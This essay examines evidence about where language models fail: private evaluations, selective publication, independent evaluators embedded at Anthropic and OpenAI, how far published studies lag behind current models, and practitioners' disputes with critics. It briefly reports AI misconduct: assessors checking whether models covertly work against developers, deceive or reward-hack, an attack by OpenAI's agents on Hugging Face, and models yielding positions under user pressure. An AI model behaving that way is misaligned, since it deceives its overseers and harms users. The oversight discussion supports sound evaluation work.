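The Y Combinator hosts describe a similar problem with customers' knowledge. They say a founder testing a product that handles tractor warranties has to sit beside the regional sales manager and learn which claims the company would honour. Even the founder's own engineers can't use the manager's decisions until someone turns them into test cases.

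Academic incentives probably matter too, but this is an inference with little testimony to support it. Journals and conferences favour findings that apply widely, and "this leasing assistant double-books tours" sounds too narrow. Published work fits this explanation. For example, Asgari and colleagues presented their tests of medical notes as a general framework for assessing clinical safety. But they may have thought a framework would be more useful, so this doesn't show that anyone decided against writing a narrower paper.

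Findings also go out of date. A team could spend a month writing up a failure that the next model fixes, and academic publishing takes much longer than a month. Founders at the OpenAI dinner worried about "eval drift", in which a live product gradually diverges from its tests as models and other parts change, and OpenAI advises companies to keep maintaining and extending their tests. These accounts are good evidence that tests need upkeep. This plausibly puts people off publishing, but the founders and OpenAI were talking about maintaining products, not writing papers.

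### Where to look instead

An outsider who wants this evidence has to look beyond academic papers.

| Source | What it can show | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering posts | How a team found and fixed a problem | The traces, and the problems it couldn't fix |
| Courses and talks | Worked examples, with the reasoning behind them | A searchable text, and the number of cases |
| System cards, which developers publish with new models | Test results and known weaknesses of the model | How customers' products behave |
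| Postmortems | What caused a failure that users noticed | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Open test sets | The exact tasks, and sometimes every answer | Examples from private use |

Open test sets are the easiest to check. Carlini's *My benchmark for large language models* (2024) presents a personal collection of tests and lets readers click on any result to see what the model wrote. In one test, a model must write a program that draws an American flag. The benchmark runs the program and asks a second model, which can interpret images, whose flag the image shows.

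A personal collection like this covers only what one person wants from a model, but headline benchmarks can be narrow too. The blogger ezyang (2025) pointed out that the coding benchmarks in Google's main table for Gemini 2.5 Pro used contest problems, teaching exercises and bug fixes.

Courses and talks can be informative, but many also advertise something. Maven's *How OpenAI Customers Use Evals To Build Better AI Products* is a video lesson that includes company case studies and a preview of OpenAI's evaluation products. Customers who ran evaluations and got nothing from them are unlikely to appear in such a lesson.

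A search of academic databases will miss most of these sources because the databases mainly index papers. A web search is better, but the searcher has to know the terms practitioners use. Someone who searches for "validity of language model assessment" may not find a post about "evals", and a search for "hallucination" may miss a post about a leasing assistant if the post never uses that word.

Recorded talks are even harder to find, because their transcripts can get names and terms wrong. In InfoCaptor's transcript, Parahelp is sometimes "Powerhel", Replit is "Replet", and "RAG", a common abbreviation for answering with retrieved documents, seems to have become "rack". Someone searching the text for these terms could easily miss the passage, even though a person watching the video would understand them.

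### Bad results stay private too

Critics can fairly object that a company whose product works badly can give all the same reasons for secrecy. A vendor whose scribe passes 60% of its private tests can withhold the result and cite patients' privacy. If a vendor announces that its scribe passes 98%, nobody outside the company can check whether the tests were hard or the grader was reliable.

Selective publication can make a whole industry look better than it is, even if every published figure is accurate. For example, if 100 companies test their products, 40 might get good results. If all 40 publish but only five of the other 60 do, a reader will see 45 results, 89% of them good, although only 40% of the products did well.

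Private evidence can also be less clear-cut than the public statement based on it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in a private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers who saw only the public wording, which wasn't plainly false, couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

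It can be just as hard to find out whether a company has fixed a problem. Casper and three co-authors collected 449 outside evaluations of frontier models for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Of 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that it linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, but outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that did nothing.

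The objection is strongest against companies that publish a score and withhold everything else. The reasons for secrecy mostly apply to particular conversations and test items. A company that sells a medical scribe could reveal that its product sometimes adds invented physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations, and how many notes it checked, without exposing any patient or test question. It might lose some sales, but it shouldn't present that commercial reason for secrecy as concern for privacy.

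### Letting outside evaluators in

One way to check private claims is to let independent people see the evidence without publishing all of it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do this after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their pay not to depend on their findings.

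In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish some safety information because criminals might use it or because it was commercially sensitive. It also announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks.

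OpenAI announced a narrower programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises the plans of its four assessors, using Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
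|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and probably the monitors meant to catch it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

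NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the program falls well short of the "employee-like access" promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

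The evaluators can't publish everything they learn. Transluce may not report results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove other confidential information. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

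These limits can remove most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Redaction had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. METR stated in that report that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

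METR, Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions, which is better than a company's unsupported word. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement, but they know roughly where the gaps are.

The arrangements do little to reveal ordinary product failures, because the evaluators are mostly looking for dangerous behaviour by models and weaknesses in the safeguards against it. OpenAI has dozens of internal tests for particular products and tasks, which seem to fall outside the evaluators' main work. The maker of the clinic's scribe may use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the transcripts and corrected notes belong to other organisations, and an evaluator at the model's developer has no reason to see them.

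A hospital could do something similar for its own scribe by having an outside tester compare notes with transcripts on the premises, then publish the failure modes and how often each occurred. The hospital would need a lawful way to share the transcripts with the tester, and a contract that doesn't let the vendor block publication.

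## The age of the models in published studies

Outsiders who can't see a company's private tests can still read published research and check its methods. But the models in a study are often old by the time it comes out, and many abstracts present results from one or two models as facts about "AI". Readers can therefore be misled about current models even when a study is right about the ones it tested.

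### How an accurate study can mislead

Suppose some doctors test the cheaper version of a chatbot's model on 200 written cases in early 2025. They switch off its reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and don't let it search the web. It diagnoses 60% of the cases correctly. Their paper comes out in mid-2026, and they conclude in the abstract that AI misses two in five diagnoses.

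The 60% figure may be accurate, but a better version of the model was already available when the doctors ran their test, and newer models have come out since. Even the cheap version might have done better with reasoning or web search. Readers can't learn any of this from the abstract alone.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how such choices could add up on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In its example, nine downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps were measured directly on that benchmark, and each of those also involves switching to an older model. The example shows that moderate losses can multiply, but not how large those losses are in a typical paper.

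### How far behind the best model

Gringras and Salahshoor also made the largest attempt to measure the problem. They searched a catalogue of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that reported a numerical result from testing a named model on a task.

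They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For each paper,

gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so a paper that tested only Sonnet when Opus was the best model available would have a gap of 7.9 points. Across the 12,668 papers with enough information to calculate the gap, the median was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was roughly ten months of progress behind.

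Some gap is inevitable, since nobody can test a better model than the best one available. Its size matters, but the estimate depends heavily on guesswork. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When a paper named only "ChatGPT", they counted it as GPT-3.5. The table shows how the median shifts when they change one assumption or use fewer papers.

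| Analysis | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Testing on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Testing a year before publication | 3.83 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| Only the 746 scorable papers that state their test date | 3.52 |

The main analysis probably overstates how far behind journal papers were when the researchers ran their tests. It assumes 180 days between testing and publication, which is roughly the usual time from submission to publication and leaves no time for analysing the results and writing them up. Assuming a full year brings the median gap close to the 3.52 points of the papers that state their test dates. However, those 746 papers may come from more careful teams that choose better models, so the gap could well be larger for the others. For someone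 who reads a paper on the day it comes out, 14.84 is the more relevant figure, because new models have appeared since the test.

Guessing which model "ChatGPT" refers to also tends to overstate the gap. The full text identified the model in 189 of the papers whose abstracts said only "ChatGPT". The guess had overstated the gap in 119 of them and never understated it. Correcting all 189 left the overall median at 10.45, but they are only a tenth of the 1,897 papers with this problem.

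There is better evidence that the gap is growing. The main estimate is that it grows by 4.07 points a year, and the estimates range from 1.83 to 6.03 depending on the assumption about test dates. The models in papers are improving, but only about two-thirds as fast as the best models. The gap has grown unevenly, from a median of 2.21 points in papers from 2024 to 14.01 in papers from 2025 onwards.

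### Whether critical papers test older models

People who dismiss unfavourable research sometimes suspect that critics get poor results because they test poor models. If that were generally true, papers with unfavourable conclusions would use more outdated models than papers with favourable conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this, allowing for differences in field, year and journal.

They decided in advance to count a difference only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero and its sign stayed the same in at least 90% of simulations of labelling errors. Unfavourable papers were 0.29 points closer to the best model, but the interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so the result did not meet this standard.

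The pattern varies between groups of papers. In journals, the unfavourable papers were 0.90 points further behind, but among preprints (papers posted online before peer review) they were 1.72 points closer. Unfavourable papers were slightly further behind in 2024 and slightly closer from 2025. The researchers compared many such groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, and all these differences are small next to a median gap of 10.45 points.

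This suggests that criticism in the research literature doesn't come mainly from its most outdated tests. A newer model might still have changed the results of a particular paper. Papers set different tasks, and a model can do badly because the task is hard or because the model is old.

### When one model becomes "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, with an interval from 47% to 58%. The language model that classified the abstracts put the share at about 43%, which the researchers corrected using 231 human-labelled papers. The odds of an abstract making such a general claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Their measure does not distinguish general claims based on ten leading models from those based on a single cheap model.

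Details missing from a paper's abstract are often missing from the full text too. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether the mode was on. For models that could use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had access to them.

Part of the remedy is to report results in the past tense, naming the model and the date it was queried. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". The first sentence will still be true in ten years, but the second may already be false when the paper is published.

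### Measuring age in time

Iacono measured how long the newest model in a paper had been out when the paper appeared. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) did the same with a much larger collection of papers, and *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) did it for medicine only.

| Study | Papers | Measure | Result |
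|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 | Points behind the best model at testing | Median 10.45 |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 | Age of the newest model at publication | Median 474 days |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 | Time since the newest named model family's latest release | Mean of about 18 months in spring 2026 |
| Iacono | 40 | Age of the newest model at publication | Median 281 days |

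Iacono's median is lower partly because 35% of the papers (14 of 40) were preprints, compared with 8% of Gabashvili's. Iacono also chose papers for variety, so the median doesn't describe the whole field. Gabashvili's medical papers had a median of 14.2 months, the same as Kim and colleagues had found in a separate study of 5,343 medical papers.

Gabashvili's collection runs to late November 2026 and shows how the ages have changed:

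| Year of publication | Median model age | Published after a newer model from the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 | 531 days | 97.0% |

Part of the jump after 2023 was unavoidable, because a model released in late 2022 couldn't be very old in 2023. Gabashvili also found most of the earlier papers through existing reviews and nearly all of those from 2026 through new searches, which makes the years harder to compare.

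The median dipped in 2026, while the mean in the medical study kept rising. Both can be true because a few very old models raise a mean much more than a median. In Gabashvili's data, a tenth of papers used models at least 996 days old in 2025 and at least 1,295 days old in 2026. The gap in ability can also grow while the age in days stays the same, since a 500-day-old model is further behind if developers have been releasing better ones more quickly.

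Of 538 journal papers with usable dates, 74% tested models that already had a newer successor from the same developer when the journal received the paper, so slow peer review is only part of the problem. Gabashvili's abstract gives 80.6%, which excludes papers published before any successor was released. The median model was 299 days old at submission, and publication typically took another 137 days. Gabashvili had submission dates for only a third of the journal papers, and other journals may have rejected some of these papers first.

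### Why randomised trials are furthest behind

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials used older models than any other kind of original study. In the median trial the newest model was 21 months old, compared with three months in the median preprint. After adjusting for publication date, they estimated that the models in trials were about 14 months older than those in otherwise unclassified studies. A second statistical method gave a difference of about five months, which was no longer significant once they corrected for multiple comparisons.

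The researchers attribute the trials' lag behind current models to the choice of model, not the length of the trials. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used a family whose developer had stopped updating it, often GPT-3.5. The 22 trials that named a family still in development lagged no further behind than other studies.

The study's method makes this explanation less convincing. It treats every paper that names GPT-4 as using the latest GPT-4 release before publication, so a two-year trial that started with GPT-4 in 2023 would look as current as a quick test published on the same day. A trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, a normal choice at the time, would count as having chosen a discontinued model when it was published in 2025. Long trials could still explain much of the difference.

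### From "old" to "wrong"

A study's conclusion isn't wrong just because the model it tested is old. Gringras and Salahshoor warn, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A reader who rejects the conclusion as a guide to the present has to assume that a newer model would do enough better at the same task to change it.

The age of the model in a study matters only to readers who care about the newest models. Many people use a free chatbot, or one their employer approved a year ago, and a study of an older model may describe theirs better than a test of the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to measure the gap against affordable models too, but they lacked historical prices.

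Slow studies can also answer questions that quick tests can't. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study in which people often got wrong health advice from AI, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The technology columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the study used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which is a good reason not to apply its error rate to newer models. But to find out whether a newer model copes better with the way people describe their symptoms, someone would have to repeat the study with people, because testing the model on tidy written cases wouldn't show this.

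Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. Scores, rankings and claims about what AI can't do tend to go out of date quickly, while findings about trust, learning or working habits may last longer. In METR's trial of experienced programmers, the measured slowdown is out of date, but the finding about people's misjudgement may well still hold. Nobody has yet tested how well Iacono's categories predict which findings last.

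### What changed with newer models

Running the same test on a newer model is the most direct way to find out whether a result still holds. Only three of Iacono's 40 papers clearly did this. Other studies compare older and newer models on the same test, with mixed results.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on 948 questions from real patients and used an LLM judge to compare their answers with doctors' replies. GPT-4o answered 18.6% fully correctly and GPT-5 answered 41.2%, so the GPT-4o figure would badly understate GPT-5's performance. But the improvement came mostly from partly correct answers becoming fully correct, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed, from 11.7% to 11.3%. Someone worried about dangerous advice could therefore have drawn much the same conclusion from either model.

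Some sweeping claims about language models become outdated within months. In the first experiments of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), every model eventually abandoned a well-founded position, or at least suspended judgement, when a user kept arguing. A few months later, the researchers tested those models' successors, and some kept their positions on key points.

Other weaknesses persist. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more capable Claude models were better at predicting which tasks they could solve, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), nearly all models mishandled patients' uncertain answers more than 90% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, had the highest failure rate, at 99.1%.

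A problem can even grow as models improve. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new questions to be unstudied, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgements but had a larger gap between their judgements and their answers.

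A comparison over time can also mislead if the judge has changed. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated older tests of mental health chatbots. With the original GPT-4o judge, the results were nearly identical to the published ones. For another benchmark, the original judges were no longer available, and newer ones gave the same answers lower scores. Comparing those scores with the published ones might have suggested that the chatbots had got worse.

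These examples show that a model's age can matter a great deal, a little or not at all. They aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how often a newer model would overturn a published conclusion.

### Better reporting and selective reruns

The cheapest remedy is for researchers to state exactly what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, with three items as a minimum:

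- the exact version of the model
- whether the claim is about the best models, those in practical use or one particular version
- whether reasoning mode was on, if the model has one

This would take about two sentences. The minimum leaves out the test date, although missing dates are a major reason their own estimate of the gap is so uncertain. Their template for journals requires the date and the version but not the other two items, and they haven't yet reconciled the two lists.

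A study can easily give the date of its answers. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, a psychiatry paper from August 2026, notes that its answers date from mid-2025 and that two of the products it tested have changed since.

Checklists do little unless journals enforce them. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of AI, has called for reports to state the software version since 2020. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version, access date or similar detail for only half of the randomised trials that named a model. They looked only at titles and abstracts, so the full papers may include these details more often.

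However well a study reports its test, nobody can repeat it once the model is gone. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that developers update most major models continuously, so even the original researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Gabashvili suggests releasing the prompts, code and outputs before peer review is complete. Other people could then regrade the old answers after the model has gone, though public test cases may end up in the training data of later models.

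Rerunning every study after every release would waste effort. Iacono recommends rerunning a study when an important conclusion depends on what current models can do, using a small set of cases chosen in advance and leaving the original results in place. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) used a similar format for a whole study, testing six models in August 2026, adding five newer ones in September and reporting the two groups separately.

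The small set has to include cases that the old model got right. Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 30 of 200 notes, and each consultation was equally likely to cause one. If the researchers reran the same scribe on only those 30 consultations, it would get about 25 of them right by chance. A new version could look like a large improvement without being any better, and the researchers would miss any new errors in the other 170.

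Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials treat the model as a replaceable part. A hospital could study whether an AI scribe saves doctors time and let the vendor update the model during the trial. The result would be less tied to one release, but it would average over several versions. The researchers would have to record which version produced each note, or they couldn't tell whether an update had helped or done harm.

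Testing the best models also costs money, which may be one reason researchers choose older or cheaper ones. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to current models and to require grant holders to report which models they used.

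## The argument that public critics overlook this evidence

Some practitioners complain about more than outdated papers. They argue that people who build with language models know a great deal about where the models fail, and that critics write as if nobody did. Some critics deserve this complaint. But others make claims that failure rates can't settle, and practitioners often know less about those rates than the people making the complaint assume.

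The argument goes like this:

1. Practitioners know in detail where models fail.
2. That knowledge bears on what critics claim.
3. Critics rarely draw on it.
4. So much public criticism misstates where and how often models fail.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because critics can ignore practitioners' evidence and still be right. The argument also has to assume that critics have no other good way to find out where models fail. Sometimes they have one, for example when a court publishes the details of a failure.

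### Different tools, different impressions

The programmer Thomas Ptacek made the best-known version of this argument in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (June 2025), addressed to friends he considers smarter than himself who think AI is a fad. He argued that they and the enthusiasts were using different tools. Sceptics, he said, ask for code on ChatGPT's web page, paste it into an editor and find that it doesn't work, while enthusiasts use an agent that reads the project's files, writes code, runs it and tries again if it fails.

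If the agent's model calls a function that doesn't exist, the program produces an error message, and the agent usually fixes the mistake before the programmer sees it. For this reason, Ptacek called hallucination more or less a solved problem for programmers. He also thought anyone who had last tried the tools six months earlier was out of date.

He read every line his model wrote, and almost none of it went into a project without edits. He described programmers who give agents 13 jobs, go out for a while and then review the results. They throw three away, send five back with comments and accept five. 62% of the first attempts aren't good enough, but the programmer still has five finished jobs for little effort. A critic who complains that most of an agent's work needs fixing and an enthusiast who can't imagine working without agents could both be describing these 13 jobs.

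Ptacek limited his argument to software and was inclined to believe the sceptics about art, music and writing. Willison (2025) wrote that the essay's frustrated tone captured how it can feel to argue that language models are useful. He also quoted a later comment in which Ptacek said he had mainly wanted to disrupt a stalemate of "uninformed arguments".

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team and a former director of AI at Tesla, offered an explanation for the disagreement over what language models can do. He said many people had tried a free version of ChatGPT, often the year before, and were still laughing at its mistakes. Others paid for the newest coding agents, used them for technical work and were astonished. He thought both groups were accurately describing what they had seen.

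Willison (2026) quoted the two reasons Karpathy gave for such uneven progress. Developers can train a model on programming tasks with automatic checks, such as whether the code passes its tests, but there is no similar check for good writing. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so developers put more effort into it. Critics can therefore have the best model and still see little progress, and a novelist who pays for the most expensive subscription may be right that its prose is as dull as last year's.

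VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, similarly contrast a manager who uses AI for searches and emails with a data scientist at Anthropic who spends all day watching it improve. They add that the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them. The manager and the data scientist are invented examples, so the column doesn't measure the gap between such people.

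### Why a viral failure has no denominator

The argument works best against critics who rely on viral failures. A video of a chatbot getting an easy question wrong shows one failure, but viewers can't tell how often chatbots fail on similar questions, because hardly anyone posts the sensible answers.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million easy questions a day. It will give 100 wrong answers a day if it gets one in a million wrong, and ten million if it gets one in ten wrong. At either error rate, someone will soon get a wrong answer funny enough to post.

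Bayes' rule shows how little the video should change a viewer's mind about which rate is correct:

P(high | video) / P(low | video) = [P(high) / P(low)] × [P(video | high) / P(video | low)]

Here "high" means a rate of one in ten and "low" means one in a million. A video was almost certain to appear at either rate, so the last fraction is close to 1. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before watching should still think so afterwards.

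A failure would be much more informative if only 20 people had each asked the chatbot one question. The chance of at least one wrong answer would be 88% at the high rate, compared with about 0.002% at the low rate.

A viral failure shows that the error can happen, which is enough to refute a company's claim that it can't. Other people can also try to reproduce it. If ten people put the same question to the same version of a model and eight get a wrong answer, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 49% to 94%. That would be good evidence that the model often fails on that question, but not that it often fails on easy questions in general.

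Success stories also come without a count of total attempts. Ptacek quotes a friend who felt that colleagues without AI were standing still, and describes how a model took seconds to spot a fault that his team had complained about for months. A programmer who blogs as Ludicity answers in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* with anecdotes of his own, including one about an agent that spent five hours failing to fix some tests. All these stories may be true, but readers can't tell from them how often agents succeed.

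### How much practitioners know

Practitioners can often describe a failure well but are less reliable about how often it happens. Many teams have no fixed set of tests, and the developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. That trial used tools from early 2025, just before Ptacek's essay. It is a reason to doubt his friend's account of how much faster he was, though it didn't test Ptacek's claim that agents catch invented functions.

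Ludicity makes a similar point about the friend. Ptacek vouches for him by saying he has no reason to lie, but people can also be wrong because they are excited about a new tool.

Bennett (2026), in *Let's talk about LLMs*, found the same weakness in a report that enthusiasts kept sending him. The report came from DORA, a Google research programme that studies how companies deliver software. It linked AI to better productivity and code quality, but as far as Bennett could tell, both findings came from what people said about their own work. It also linked AI to more releases that needed urgent repairs.

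Bennett cites figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic checks on other companies' code. The success rate for adding changes to a project's main version had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. For a team that makes five changes a day, a fall from 90% to 70% would mean three breakages every two days instead of one. These figures don't show how much of the fall was due to AI. A failed check also means someone has caught a mistake, perhaps before it reached any customers.

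People with the most access to AI may read only a small part of its output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone using a single chat window might read every answer, while an Anthropic employee sees far more of what the models can do but has to take much of the output on trust.

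Insiders also have money and pride at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, so any employee who owns shares has a reason to want outsiders to admire its products. Someone who has spent two years mastering coding agents won't want to hear that the time was wasted. Critics can have interests too. Ludicity's business sells conventional engineering, though he believes he could make far more money by selling AI.

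A financial interest is a good reason to ask for the records behind a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some insiders' statements go against their interests. Anthropic had little to gain from publicly admitting that its changes had made Claude Code worse, so the admission is easier to believe.

### Criticisms that don't depend on error rates

Much criticism of AI has little to do with how often models make mistakes. The table gives some common objections and what would happen to each if models became much more accurate.

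| Criticism | Effect of far fewer errors |
|---|---|
| AI gives people wrong medical advice | Could largely answer it |
| Companies waste money on AI that doesn't work | Would weaken it |
| Developers trained models on people's work without permission | None |
| Data centres use too much electricity | Little, and wider use could make it worse |
| AI takes readers and income from publishers | Could make it worse |
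| AI will put people out of work | Could make it worse |
| A few companies are gaining too much power | Could make it worse |

In *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins (2025) argues that chatbots that search the web reword publishers' articles and deprive the publishers of visitors. Publishers then put their work behind paywalls, which shut out both chatbots and ordinary readers. A perfect AI summary would deprive publishers of more visitors than one full of mistakes, because the mistakes give people a reason to open the article.

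Hutchins also worries that people who rely on AI will lose their skills, as they would lose a language they stopped speaking. More accurate models might make this worse, since people would have less need to check the answers.

Ptacek says programmers have no right to raise the copyright objection, because so many of them defend piracy. Ludicity rightly objects that even if programmers are hypocrites, that doesn't make it acceptable for large companies to take other people's work. Ptacek hardly disagrees with the critics about jobs. He thinks AI may displace many programmers and doesn't know whether people will be better off.

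*Some thoughts on LLM coding* shows that technical knowledge doesn't necessarily resolve such worries. Its author has trained and fine-tuned models, designed evaluations and built agents, but is still deeply worried about AI for reasons the essay calls non-technical.

A practitioner who answers a complaint about copyright with an error rate hasn't addressed the complaint. Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating a legal complaint as evidence of poor performance. If a company trained its model on stolen books, that may be a good reason to sue, but it doesn't show that the model summarises consultations badly.

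Outsiders can also discover harms that no product team was measuring. The traces from a search chatbot don't show how many readers a newspaper has lost. Teams can miss harms to users too. In one case, a young woman had to point out that a training chatbot was patronising. A critic who raises a new kind of harm hasn't overlooked the team's evidence, because the team has no evidence about that harm.

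### A limit that perfect code wouldn't remove

Bennett's main objection would hold even if models never made a mistake. He takes it from the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Much of their work is deciding what a program should do, and writing code faster doesn't speed that up.

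If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks suggested setting aside one-sixth of a project's time for writing code. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the whole project would be only 1.2 times as fast. To get a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the work.

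Practitioners' knowledge is relevant to this objection because they can find out which parts of the work AI speeds up. Brooks also allowed half of a project's time for testing, and today's agents run tests and fix many of the faults they find. If AI did the coding and the testing instantly, the limit would rise from 1.2 times to three times. That is still well short of ten, but it would be a very large gain for most companies. But if people must spend longer reviewing what the agents wrote, the gain will be smaller than the formula gives.

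### Critics who use the tools

Several of the best-known technical critics use language models themselves. Hutchins says he uses them regularly. In one experiment, he gave a model several thousand dollars and let it trade shares on its own. The model often quoted prices from its training data, which were more than a year old, instead of looking up current ones. He describes the situation and the error clearly enough that an engineer could easily write a test for this failure.

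Ludicity uses ChatGPT to find bugs and has watched several recordings of people programming with AI. He thought AI looked useful for some tedious problems, but nowhere near fast enough to put its users far ahead of other engineers. Bennett drew much of his case from reports that supporters of AI had recommended to him.

These writers show that informed critics exist, but we can't judge from their essays how common they are, because people who write thousands of words about coding agents probably know more about them than most people who share a screenshot. In the research literature, at least, papers with unfavourable conclusions didn't use noticeably older models than other papers did.

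People who use language models can still be wrong about how the technology will develop. In August 2025, Hutchins thought that language models had stopped improving or soon would. But in METR's pilot, people worked much faster with Claude Fable 5 than with Claude Opus 4.6, and both models came out after his essay.

Critics also can't use evidence that companies keep private, such as a clinic's transcripts or the behavior of an unreleased model. But they can read postmortems and developers' reports on their models, and they can usually find out which model produced a bad answer. Where the evidence is missing, they can make a narrower claim. A critic can say "This scribe left out a 'no' in two of my notes" without seeing the vendor's tests, but would need those tests to say that AI scribes can't be trusted with negations. Insiders can also claim more than they can show. An engineer who says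 that critics would change their minds if they saw his company's tests has given them nothing to check.

Evidence can also fail to pass between people in the same company. Willison (2026) quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who thinks enthusiasts and sceptics are both right. The enthusiasts see teams make sudden leaps with AI, while the sceptics see companies release code faster than anyone can read it, until nobody understands the system. They often work on the same team, but Majors says there is "no natural feedback loop" between them. Someone who finishes a feature in an afternoon may never hear from the colleague who later has to repair it.

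### "You used the wrong model"

Practitioners often answer a bad result by saying that the critic should have used a newer model. Ludicity finds this suspicious because enthusiasts sounded just as confident six months earlier, when by their own account the tools weren't good enough. Bennett calls the reply "self-discrediting". He argues that if every new model is supposed to be the revolutionary one, the people who said so about the previous models must have been wrong, so nobody should believe them now.

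This is a good reason to distrust people who have announced several revolutions, but it is weak evidence about the latest model. Someone who was wrong three times may be right the fourth, and testing the model is how to find out. Many advocates also make the weaker claim that each model is better than the last, which can be true every time.

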